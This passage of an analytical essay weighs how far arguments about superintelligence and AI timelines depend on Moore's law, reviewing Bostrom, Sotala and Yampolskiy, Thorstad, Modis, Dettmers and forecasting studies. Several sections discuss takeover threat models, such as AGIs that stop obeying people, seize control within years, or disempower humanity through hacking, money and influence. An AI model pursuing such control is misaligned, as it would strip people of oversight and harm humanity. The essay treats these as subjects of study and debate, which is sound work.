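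Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" lists the end of Moore's law among the "speed bumps" that could delay AI, along with the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society and a decision not to build AI. It lists more hardware among the "accelerators", along with better algorithms, larger datasets and several others. Muehlhauser and Salamon expect hardware to become far more powerful within a few decades, even if its power grows more slowly than exponentially.

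The claim that hardware will become "far more powerful" is safe mainly because it is vague. Suppose hardware has just doubled in power over two years and keeps gaining that same fixed amount every two years. In thirty years it will be 8.5 times as powerful as it is now. If it keeps doubling instead, it will be about 33,000 times as powerful. Both count as "far more powerful", but many projects that are feasible with a 33,000-fold increase would be hopeless with an 8.5-fold one.

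More hardware does not produce AI by itself, in their view, because somebody still has to write the software. It helps indirectly. Existing brute-force methods run faster, researchers can try many more designs, and programs can learn from larger datasets. (A reader of the draft objected that bigger disks make room for a dataset without creating a useful one.)

Their chess example shows how much software can contribute. Deep Blue used about 1.5 trillion instructions per second against Kasparov in 1997. In 2003, Deep Junior played at about the same level, drawing a match with Kasparov, on about 15 billion. The computation required fell by a factor of 100 in six years, halving about every 11 months. Hardware that doubles every two years improves by a factor of eight in the same period. The comparison is rough, because Deep Blue relied on special chess chips whose work is hard to measure in instructions,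 and chess is an unusually well-defined problem. Still, it shows why a forecast based only on hardware can get the date badly wrong.

Whole brain emulation is an exception to these arguments. Its software would be copied from the brain, so hardware trends are more useful for forecasting it than for forecasting other paths to AI. The remaining problems, scanning and modeling, look more like engineering problems than missing insights. An end to hardware growth would therefore set back emulation more directly than any other path.

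Chalmers had reached a similar view two years earlier. He concluded from the history of AI that software was the biggest bottleneck, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that hardware extrapolation was "not a good guide here". *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010) sets out a version of the hardware argument in which the software probably follows within two decades of cheap brain-level processing, so human-level AI probably arrives before 2060. Chalmers was in effect rejecting the step from cheap processing to the software within two decades.

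This made his forecast much less precise. He stipulated that AI would arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, and that AI above the human level would follow "soon after", meaning within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, by 2040, but gave it a probability somewhat above one-half by 2100. His argument from brain emulation was similar. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be an AI. He supported the second premise by pointing to the general progress of science rather than to a trend in chips, but an emulation still needs a computer fast enough to run it.

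Progress since 2010 suggests that software and hardware bottlenecks are harder to separate than Chalmers implied. Krizhevsky and his colleagues won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with a network that relied on a learning procedure known since the 1980s. They added some useful refinements, but they also had graphics cards and over a million labelled images. An observer in 2010 could easily have concluded that the right algorithm was missing, when researchers already had most of it but lacked the computing power and data to show that it worked.

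People can believe in Moore's law without expecting AI soon. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, list Gordon Moore himself among the scientists who considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) remote. They define AGI as AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including unfamiliar ones.

### Gradual automation and three kinds of sudden takeoff

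Sotala and Yampolskiy make two separate arguments for catastrophic risk, and the first is about jobs. Companies automate work when machines do it more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors. They now often have to redesign a system for each new task. An AGI could learn new tasks without that expense, so companies would hand over more and more work to AGIs, and eventually more and more decisions. Humans would find it increasingly hard to replace the AGIs, even if the AGIs stopped obeying them. This argument does not require AI to improve suddenly or computers to keep doubling in power.

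The argument from gradual automation requires AGIs to cost less than people. Suppose the first AGI costs 100 times a human wage to run. If price-performance doubles every two years, the AGI will become cheaper than the human in about 13 years. If it doubles every ten years, this will take about 66 years, or less if better algorithms reduce the computation the AGI needs. Slow hardware growth would therefore delay gradual automation considerably, but would prevent it only if costs stopped falling before they reached the human wage.

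The second argument is that AGIs might become powerful suddenly. Sotala and Yampolskiy define a "hard takeoff" as one in which an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years. They divide hard takeoffs by whether more hardware, better hardware, or better software drives them.

Quantity matters if there is a computing overhang, meaning that much more cheap hardware than AGI needs already exists when somebody finds the software. Developers could then run thousands or millions of copies at once. This route depends most on the existing trend. Sotala and Yampolskiy put the fastest supercomputer in November 2012 at 10¹⁶ FLOPS and the five-hundredth fastest at 10¹³, and they cite estimates for the brain of 10¹⁴ (Moravec) and 10¹⁷ (Bostrom). They write that "if such trends continue", there may be an overhang by the time the software exists. They don't say whether the trends will continue,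 and they never mention Moore's law by name when explaining why AGI is dangerous.

On those figures, the fastest machine of 2012 could have run 100 AGIs by Moravec's estimate of the computation each needs, or a tenth of one by Bostrom's upper estimate. Running a million copies on one machine would take about 13 more doublings in the first case and 23 in the second, or 27 and 47 years at one doubling every two years. These numbers are rough, since Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that nobody can reliably convert the operations in brain estimates into FLOPS. The calculation also covers only one machine, and the world has many. They add that an AGI with money could rent a great deal of computing power for a short time.

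When they later updated the figures to June 2016, they gave the fastest machine as 10¹⁶ again and the five-hundredth as 10¹⁴. The first figure stayed the same only because it was rounded down. The record had risen roughly fivefold, from about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ to 9.3 × 10¹⁶.

An overhang can also appear without any growth in hardware. In their opening summary, Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a conceptual breakthrough that lets AGIs run on far less hardware. A hundredfold saving, like the one in chess, would immediately let existing chips run 100 times as many copies.

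In a speed explosion, AGIs design faster hardware for themselves. This requires hardware to keep improving, but the AGIs would make the improvements, so Moore's law need not hold until they arrive. If it had stopped because human engineers ran out of affordable ideas, AGIs might find more, but they would have little left to improve if chips were already close to physical limits. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the pace would depend on how much AGIs still needed humans to manufacture the hardware, though companies may have automated much of that work by then.

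An intelligence explosion driven by better software needs no hardware growth. The computer scientist Drew McDermott has objected that there are no good examples of algorithms that anyone could improve indefinitely. This objection is stronger if hardware stops improving, because even the best possible program can do only so much on a given computer. But we can't infer from it how far above the human level that limit lies.

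Sotala and Yampolskiy also explain how a software-driven takeoff could surprise people. While half of the work of AI development still requires humans, automating the other half can at most double its speed. They say that reducing the human share from 50 percent to 1 percent would make development ninety-nine times faster, although the correct figure is 50 if the human work takes up all the time. This acceleration would come from automating most of the remaining human work rather than from faster chips. They also allow for mixed scenarios, such as ten years of gradual change followed by a hardware breakthrough that sets off a hard takeoff.

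In a more recent version of this division, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip design and chip production. The production loop differs from an overhang because AI systems, once they arrive, would build additional chips rather than take over existing ones.

### Bostrom's use of trends in 2014

Bostrom's 1998 paper calculated dates from Moore's law, but on the first page of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) says that the book is not about "exponential growth". He does describe Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubles about every two weeks. But Bostrom says that the case for taking machine intelligence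 seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". He is referring mostly to curves of economic growth, so this passage does not reject Moore's law in particular.

Bostrom relies on expert surveys and multiple paths to superintelligence instead of a trend. The surveyed experts' combined median estimates were a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Bostrom thought they put too little probability on late dates, and he concluded only that such machines have a fair chance of arriving by mid-century and might come much sooner or much later. The surveys may not be independent of the hardware trend, since some respondents may have extrapolated from it.

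Nick Bostrom lists five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of human brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. He says that having several paths makes it more likely that at least one will lead to superintelligence. This is Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument applied to a list of technologies.

In the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses Moore's law against an argument for AI. The argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence, so programmers might reproduce the result by simulating evolution on a fast enough computer. Bostrom assumes that the world's animals have 10²⁵ neurons at any time and that the process took a billion years. Running it in one year would therefore mean simulating 10³⁴ neurons in real time. Simple models need about 1,000 FLOPS per neuron, more detailed ones up to 10¹⁰,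 and cruder ones perhaps only 1 to 10. He puts the total at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The fastest supercomputer of 2013, China's Tianhe-2, delivered 3.39 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and he concludes that even a century of continued Moore's law would not close the gap.

The upper figure follows from his inputs, but the lower one does not seem to. Even at 1 FLOPS per neuron, the total is 10³⁴, a thousand times the figure he printed. The table shows how long it would take to reach each target from Tianhe-2's speed.

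| FLOPS needed | Doublings | At 18 months each | At 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ (printed lower end) | 48 | 72 years | 96 years |
| 10³⁴ (lower end from his inputs) | 58 | 87 years | 116 years |
| 10⁴⁴ (upper end) | 91 | 137 years | 183 years |

Bostrom's claim that a century would not be enough is slightly too strong for the range as printed. A century is enough to reach the bottom of that range with a doubling time of either 18 or 24 months, though only just at 24 months, which is close to the tenfold increase every 6.7 years that Bostrom used. With the corrected lower end, the claim holds at 24 months and fails at 18 months only near the bottom of the range. For most of the range, the claim holds at both rates.

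Bostrom also doubts that anyone would need to repeat all of evolution. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence and was an inefficient way to produce it, so a programmer aiming for intelligence might need less computation by five, ten, or twenty-five orders of magnitude. Saving five would bring the date forward by only 25 to 33 years, while saving twenty-five would bring the lower end of the estimated range within reach of an ordinary computer. But intelligent life may also have required extraordinary luck. Observers always find themselves on a planet where it evolved, however rare such planets are, so our existence does not show that a rerun would succeed. Bostrom concludes that the evolutionary argument puts no useful limit on how hard AI is or when it will come, even granting a century of exponential growth in computing power.

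Bostrom's case for expecting machine superintelligence does not depend on Moore's law, but part of his case for a fast takeoff draws on its history. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the speed of takeoff, a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and over a longer period hardware would tend to improve according to Moore's law. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad describes another argument, which starts from Bostrom's claim that roughly constant design effort has doubled the capacity of computing systems every 18 months. If I is a system's capability, constant effort then gives dI/dt = cI, which is ordinary exponential growth. Once the system does the designing, effort grows along with I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = kI². Each doubling then takes half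 as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion. Thorstad denies that the effort was constant, and without that premise the equations don't follow.

Another way to avoid relying on trends is to argue from what physics allows. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that physical law permits minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep and can copy themselves. That would remain true if chips stopped improving. But we can't infer from a physical limit how quickly engineers will approach it, or whether they will find it worth the cost.

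### How far the paths depend on hardware

The calculation that turned four 30 percent chances into 76 percent treats the paths as independent, but many of them depend on computing power. Emulation needs it to run the brain model, machine learning needs it for training, and researchers looking for better algorithms need it for experiments. If hardware growth slows, so will most of these paths. Bar-Hillel's marbles are a poor model for this because drawing a white marble did not make the next one more likely to be white.

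As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are four paths and a 50% chance that hardware growth continues. Suppose also that the paths are independent of one another once we know whether it continues.

| | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each path if growth continues | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of each path if growth slows | 10% | 40% |
| At least one path, ignoring the shared dependence | 76% | 94% |
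| At least one path, allowing for it | 64% | 92% |
| At least one path, once growth is known to have slowed | 34% | 87% |

Ignoring the dependence overstates the chance for the earlier date by 12 percentage points. Learning that growth has slowed cuts the chance for that date nearly in half but makes little difference for the later date.

These results assume that slow hardware progress matters less over a longer period. That is reasonable if hardware keeps improving at all. Suppose that in 2012 some path to AI needed a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings. It would get there by 2032 at two years per doubling, and by 2072 at six. Both dates fall before 2100, but only the first falls before 2040. If hardware stopped improving, the thousandfold gain would have to come from software or spending, and even the claim about the century would be less secure.

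Defenders of the many-paths argument can reply that some paths hardly depend on chips. The clearest case is biological enhancement, since people could select embryos for intelligence using existing computers. But those children would need twenty years or more to grow up before they could do research, so this path too contributes more by 2100 than by 2040. A better reply is that progress in software may depend mainly on rare insights that arrive one after another. If so, gaining or losing computing power would change the pace of the search only a little. Chalmers's view of the bottleneck supports this reply, but the 2012 image-recognition result counts against the reply, because researchers learned that an old idea worked only once they had enough computing power.

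Most of these authors gave only dates that such reasoning can support. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote about human-level AI before 2100, and Chalmers gave odds for the same date but did not expect it before 2040. Sotala and Yampolskiy started from the claim, which they attributed to many others, that AGI would arrive in the next twenty to one hundred years. Without a hardware premise, their arguments support the later dates in that range much better than the earlier ones.

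## The case that slower hardware weakens the argument

If fast hardware growth supports the earlier dates for human-level AI, slower growth makes those dates less likely. Several critics go further and argue that whatever is slowing progress in chips will also slow AI research, so an intelligence explosion may never happen.

### S-curves and where they end

Theodore Modis, a physicist who fits growth curves to everything from oil production to deaths in car accidents, thinks that people mistake the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes natural growth with the logistic formula:

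X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here X is the size at time t, M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when X reaches half the ceiling, and α sets the steepness. Rabbits in a fenced field are the standard example. They multiply faster as their numbers rise, then more slowly as the grass runs out.

Long before the midpoint t₀, the formula reduces to the exponential X ≈ M e^(α(t − t₀)). The ceiling M and the midpoint affect it only through the product M e^(−αt₀), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. A ceiling about a thousand times higher fits just as well if the midpoint comes ten doubling times later. A forecaster can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but not the ceiling.

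Modis tried to estimate the ceiling anyway. When an S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent above it, a gap he thinks most people would notice. A trend that still looks exponential should therefore have at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it. For the upper limit, he compared a growth process to a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still destroy while it is below a tenth of its final height. He argued that a process at that stage cannot yet have a serious impact on society. From this and three historical cases, he concluded that the ceiling is at most about 14 times the level at which a trend starts to matter.

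The lower limit follows from the formula, but the upper one is based on seedlings and three examples, and it seems unreliable given his own forecasts. He expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold from their level of about 2012. Nvidia's largest graphics processor had 7.1 billion transistors that year and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold increase. That is one doubling about every three years, so he was right that growth would slow. He also predicted that internet use in the United States would level off at 72 percent of the population, although he allowed for a new wave of growth after about a decade. By 2021 more than 90 percent of American adults were online.

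Kurzweil replied to Modis in the same book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012). He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve but repeated that price-performance, unlike transistor counts, keeps growing from one technology to the next. He thought physics allowed it to improve by a further factor of trillions. Modis answered that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also flattens. That is probably true, but nobody can tell from the early part of the larger curve how high it will go, either.

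Vinge's comment on the chapter seems to me the most useful. 

He asked what level of computation and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. A ceiling on progress makes AI safer only if it lies below the dangerous level. The fastest supercomputer of late 2012 ran at about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. A sevenfold increase, the least that Modis's method allows, would have taken it to about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, just above Bostrom's upper estimate for a human brain.

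### Research that gets harder as it advances

Faster chips do little for researchers who don't know what to compute. In another chapter of the book, the cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti propose a "slowdown hypothesis", which says that each success in imitating one mental ability reveals others that nobody had counted. They define the distance between an AI and full intelligence as

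D = Σ (1 − b)

where b is the AI's performance on one mental process, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all the processes that researchers know about. Research gradually raises each b. But after some years, a share of the processes each lead to the discovery of a new one, which starts near 0.

Suppose, for example, that there is one process at first, the shortfall of each process halves every ten years, and each process leads to one new process every ten years. D is 1 at the start, 1.5 after ten years and 2.75 after twenty, even though performance on every known process keeps improving. In a milder version, later processes matter less and appear less often, and D stays near 1 for a century instead of falling to 0.

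D measures the distance to a target that researchers keep enlarging, so it can get worse even as performance improves. In the example above, average performance rises from 0 to 0.25 and then to 0.31 while D gets worse. Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that D is not an absolute measure of intelligence. An AI could also be dangerous without every ability on the list.

Plebe and Perconti's historical evidence has held up only in part. They describe the 1959 discovery of cells in the visual cortex that respond to simple features of an image. It looked like a first step toward artificial vision as good as ours, but those cells turned out to do only a small and simple part of the work of seeing. They also write that no other model had matched a small neural network Jeffrey Elman built in 1990, which picked up some grammar from a tiny vocabulary, in the following twenty years. Elman's network learned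 by predicting the next word, and GPT models learn in essentially the same way, with far more text and computation. Plebe and Perconti knew of no artificial system that could design new algorithms, but in 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster procedures for multiplying certain matrices.

Yudkowsky's published reply appeals to evolution. Natural selection took far less time to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern humans than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. If intelligence had sharply diminishing returns, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one. This counts against a general law of diminishing returns, but it is a single case, and some of what humans gained came from language and culture rather than better brains. Yudkowsky conceded in passing that exponential theories of progress are probably wrong and that Moore's law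 had already broken down, but he didn't think his argument depended on either.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that the further scientists get in understanding a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it, an effect they called the "complexity brake." They expected this to slow progress in understanding the brain, so software would fall behind even if hardware kept doubling on schedule. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be more complex than the genome that encodes it, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. But even a genome that compresses to so little data can be very hard to decipher.

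A better reply is that developers may not need to understand intelligence to build it. Since 2012 they have made most of their progress by training neural networks whose inner workings they understand poorly. This approach avoids much of the complexity brake, but it takes enormous amounts of computation. That makes it more vulnerable to a slowdown in chip improvement than an AI built from a deep theory of the mind, which might run on modest hardware.

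### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and asks what would take it so far beyond that level. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until the agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans and control humanity's future.

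Ordinary exponential growth may not be fast enough to produce an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, twenty years at one doubling every two years, and 17.9 months in Bostrom's 2014 model. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the same point in a 2018 post for CITP, the university's technology policy center. He wrote that his savings account grows exponentially at 1 percent a year, yet he does not expect a "wealth explosion". He added that computing power had grown by 60 percent a year, or about ten-billion-fold in total, without fundamentally changing human existence.

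Thorstad also doubts that rapid growth would last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model that extended the trend predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Because such growth usually levels off, he considers the singularity hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

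Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the post, noting that annual population growth had risen from 0.001 percent to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent, and that nearly every measure of human output had followed a similar pattern. This increase of about a thousandfold in growth rates makes accelerating growth less strange, but it took all of human history and tells us little about a thousandfold gain in months.

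#### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014, which companies offset by spending far more on research. An AI might do research faster than people, but it would also find new discoveries increasingly hard to make.

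Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the problems get harder relative to growth in the supply of research. Suppose AI does the research, and its output doubles whenever its capability doubles. If each doubling of capability takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. The doublings speed up if each takes only 1.5 times as much work as the last, and slow down if each takes three times as much.

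In these terms, Thorstad's semiconductor figure is less discouraging than it sounds. An eighteenfold fall over roughly 21 doublings means each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the last. If twice as much computing power meant twice as much research, chip design would be well inside the explosive range. Thorstad could fairly object to that assumption. Twice the hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, but the copies may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same experiments.

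Thorstad's objection also applies to arguments that do not assume Moore's law. Chalmers's argument depends on the claim that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent system. He supports this by contrasting Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example cannot show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement, whether or not chips improve.

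#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. The same applies to building hardware, which requires mines, factories and power plants that nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient. Thorstad concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His example supports a weaker conclusion, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. The bottleneck argument is strongest against the speed explosion, in which every round of improvement needs new chips.

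Thorstad draws a general lesson about growth from the decline of Moore's law. Besides the familiar problems of heat and factory costs, he mentions that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to expect current kinds of chips to stop improving, but they do not establish how much computation other designs could deliver or how much a dangerous AI would need.

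#### Performance that rises more slowly than hardware

The objection most relevant to hardware is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad notes that if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

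If performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, as Vinge half-jokingly suggested in 2005, then performance would improve half as fast if computing power doubled every four years instead of every two.

Felten uses chess to show how diminishing returns could slow an intelligence explosion. Chess programs' ratings have risen in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, even though both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log I. After a time T it reaches about T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. He finds this plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

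The linear growth in chess ratings partly reflects the rating scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether it has grown linearly or exponentially depends partly on the unit chosen. Thorstad uses this against his opponents by asking them what a thousandfold increase in intelligence would mean, but it also weakens his own claim that growth has been linear.

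Linear growth can also take a program far beyond human ability. Chess programs have kept improving since Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A player facing an opponent rated 700 points higher can expect to score less than 2 percent of the available game points. Chess programs reached that kind of lead without explosive growth, and taking ten years longer would have made little difference to the humans who lost to them.

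Thorstad concluded in a 2022 working paper that the growth assumptions were "implausible", but the published version calls them only "undersupported". I think the later wording is fairer to the evidence.

He shows that defenders of a rapid explosion have not made their case, which is different from showing that one cannot happen.

### Are AI chips near their limits?

Thorstad wrote about chips in general, while *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) focuses on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI. Tim Dettmers works at the Allen Institute for AI and is known for methods that let large models run on small machines. He argues that people who forecast AGI neglect the physical side of computation. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a debate recorded by FirstMark, he mainly argues that GPUs will not improve meaningfully from here, because of diminishing returns and the time and energy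 needed to move data.

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Smaller transistors make the multiplication more efficient, but they do much less for the transfer of data between memory and processor. Beyond some point, extra arithmetic units just wait for data.

Consumer graphics cards allow a rough check of Dettmers's argument. Between Nvidia's top gaming card of 2018, the RTX 2080 Ti, and the RTX 5090 of 2025, rated arithmetic per inflation-adjusted dollar rose about fivefold, while memory bandwidth per dollar only about doubled. GPUs were therefore still improving up to 2025, but data movement improved much more slowly than arithmetic, as one would expect from his argument. His claim is mostly about the years ahead, so these figures cannot settle it.

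Dan Fu published a reply a week after the essay appeared, and his employer, Together AI, summarizes it in *Research POV* (2025). Fu argues that developers use only a small part of what current chips can do, and that designing software and hardware together could improve performance by another order of magnitude. Together AI sells computing services, so it has a commercial interest in this being true. The two positions are also more compatible than their titles suggest. A tenfold gain equals about 3.3 doublings, or almost seven years of progress at Moore's two-year rate, but developers can make this gain only once because they can't use more than a chip's full capacity. If Dettmers is right about hardware, Fu's gain would delay the limit but not remove it.

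One reader objected that Dettmers had ignored analog hardware such as memristors, which can store a number and compute with it in the same place. Such devices would directly reduce the need to move data. But as with Kurzweil's succession of technologies, a promised replacement is weaker evidence than one manufacturers can already sell.

### What a slowdown would change

AI capabilities rose quickly after 2012, while chip progress was slowing. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained their 2012 image-recognition network for about six days on two graphics cards, which could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took nearly 200,000 times as many. Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, would have provided a factor of 16 over those eight years. Developers got most of the rest by buying more chips, running them for longer and using chips better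 suited to the work.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from slowing chips that AI must be slowing too. It is consistent with the claim that performance rises more slowly than hardware, and may even support it, since developers had to multiply their computation many times over to get these gains. If further gains require computation to grow by similar factors, developers will have to keep raising their spending very quickly as long as chips improve slowly.

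The remaining objection is mainly about speed. Anyone who predicts a takeoff within days or months has to explain why AI would speed up research at least as fast as research gets harder, and past growth in computing power cannot show that. Writers such as Muehlhauser and Salamon never assumed that Moore's law would continue, so slower hardware is mostly a reason to expect a delay in what they predict.

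Thorstad thinks a slower takeoff would make the argument for catastrophe harder to make in other ways. Rivals would have time to catch up, so it is less obvious that a single AI system could gain control of the world. An AI without vastly superhuman abilities would have to rely on ordinary means such as hacking, money and influence, and proponents of the argument would have to show that these are enough to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Both points are fair, but neither rules out the gradual automation that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, in which no single system needs to seize control.

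Thorstad adds that a distant threat is less urgent, because safety methods designed for today's systems may not suit later ones and future generations will be richer and better informed. This argument applies only if the threat is distant. His doubts mostly concern what happens after AI reaches roughly the human level, so they give little reason to expect that level to be far off. A sceptic who argues from slower hardware that it is far off has to forecast hardware progress, and that forecast is open to the same doubts as Kurzweil's.

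## How far ahead a technology trend can be forecast

Kurzweil and the sceptics both rely on a guess about where a trend will go next, and researchers can measure how accurate such guesses usually are. In a method called hindcasting, they take a technology with a long price record, forecast the later years using only the earlier ones, and compare the forecast with what happened. Simple extrapolation does quite well in these tests over about ten years, though less well than its admirers tend to assume.

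### Moore's law against Wright's law

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for predicting cost on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminum to transistors. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. In the paper's generalized version of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year, regardless of what anyone does. The main rival was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936. It says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

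Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The two laws did about equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), where t is time. Eliminating t gives

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−a/g)

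which is Wright's law. As long as production keeps growing at the same rate, nobody can tell the laws apart from the data.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when demand changes. Suppose that cumulative production doubles every year and cost halves every two years, so that each halving takes a fourfold increase in cumulative production. If cumulative production then doubles only every two years, cost still halves every two years under Moore's law, but every four under Wright's law. If annual production stops growing, the next halving takes 4.3 years under Wright's law and the one after that takes 17. Under Wright's law, a boom in orders for AI chips should also make them cheaper sooner. Vinge's 2007 scenario, in which disappointed customers stop paying for faster chips and progress dies out, fits Wright's law well but contradicts Moore's law read literally.

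Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of irregular production to decide between Moore's law and Wright's law. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. Even if Wright's law clearly forecast better, there would still be some doubt about whether higher production lowers costs, because lower prices also increase sales.

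### How quickly the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong forecasts from the generalized Moore's law are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so each new forecast has to start from the current cost. With an ordinary trend line, by contrast, costs are expected to return to the line soon after a bad year.

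A forecast made this way can go wrong for two reasons. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes in the data, and τ the number of years ahead. The shocks still to come add up to a variance of K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m changes, with a variance of K²/m, and that mistake repeats every year, which contributes K²τ²/m. Therefore

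variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term is small for short forecasts and exceeds the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. A forecaster who also has to estimate K multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), a correction that matters only for short records.

Moore had only about six years of data in 1965 when, as he later recalled, he "just extrapolated this line" for another ten years. With shocks as large as those in transistor costs, the formula gives such a forecast a 95 percent range that extends more than 20-fold in either direction. Moore came much closer than that, probably in part because he was lucky and knew what the industry was working on.

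Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies by making every forecast the data allowed at horizons of up to 20 years, 6,391 in all. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The shocks were correlated, so a bad year tends to follow another bad year. Adding this correlation to the model made its predictions match the data. Forecasts improved when they used more years of history, which suggests that the rates of progress were fairly stable.

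The estimate of K for transistors is 0.24, based on 38 years of cost data. The table applies that figure and the correlation to a cost that halves every two years, though the transistor costs in the data halved faster, about every 17 months. The last column converts the error into years of average progress.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95 percent range | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
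| 5 | 5.7 times cheaper | 1.3 to 25 | 4 either way |
| 10 | 32 | 3.4 to 300 | 6½ |
| 15 | 180 | 10 to 3,400 | 8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 29 to 36,000 | 10 |
| 50 | 34 million | 31,000 to 36 billion | 20 |

Without the correlation, the range would be a factor of about 5 either way after ten years and 14 after twenty. With the noisier record of memory chips, for which K is 0.38, the ten-year range would widen from a factor of about 10 either way to 35.

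For forecasts of human-level AI, uncertainty about the brain's computing power is a bigger problem than these wide ranges. A 20-year forecast that is off by ten years of progress is off by about five doublings, while Bostrom's lower and upper estimates of the brain's computing power were about ten doublings apart.

### What happens when a trend breaks

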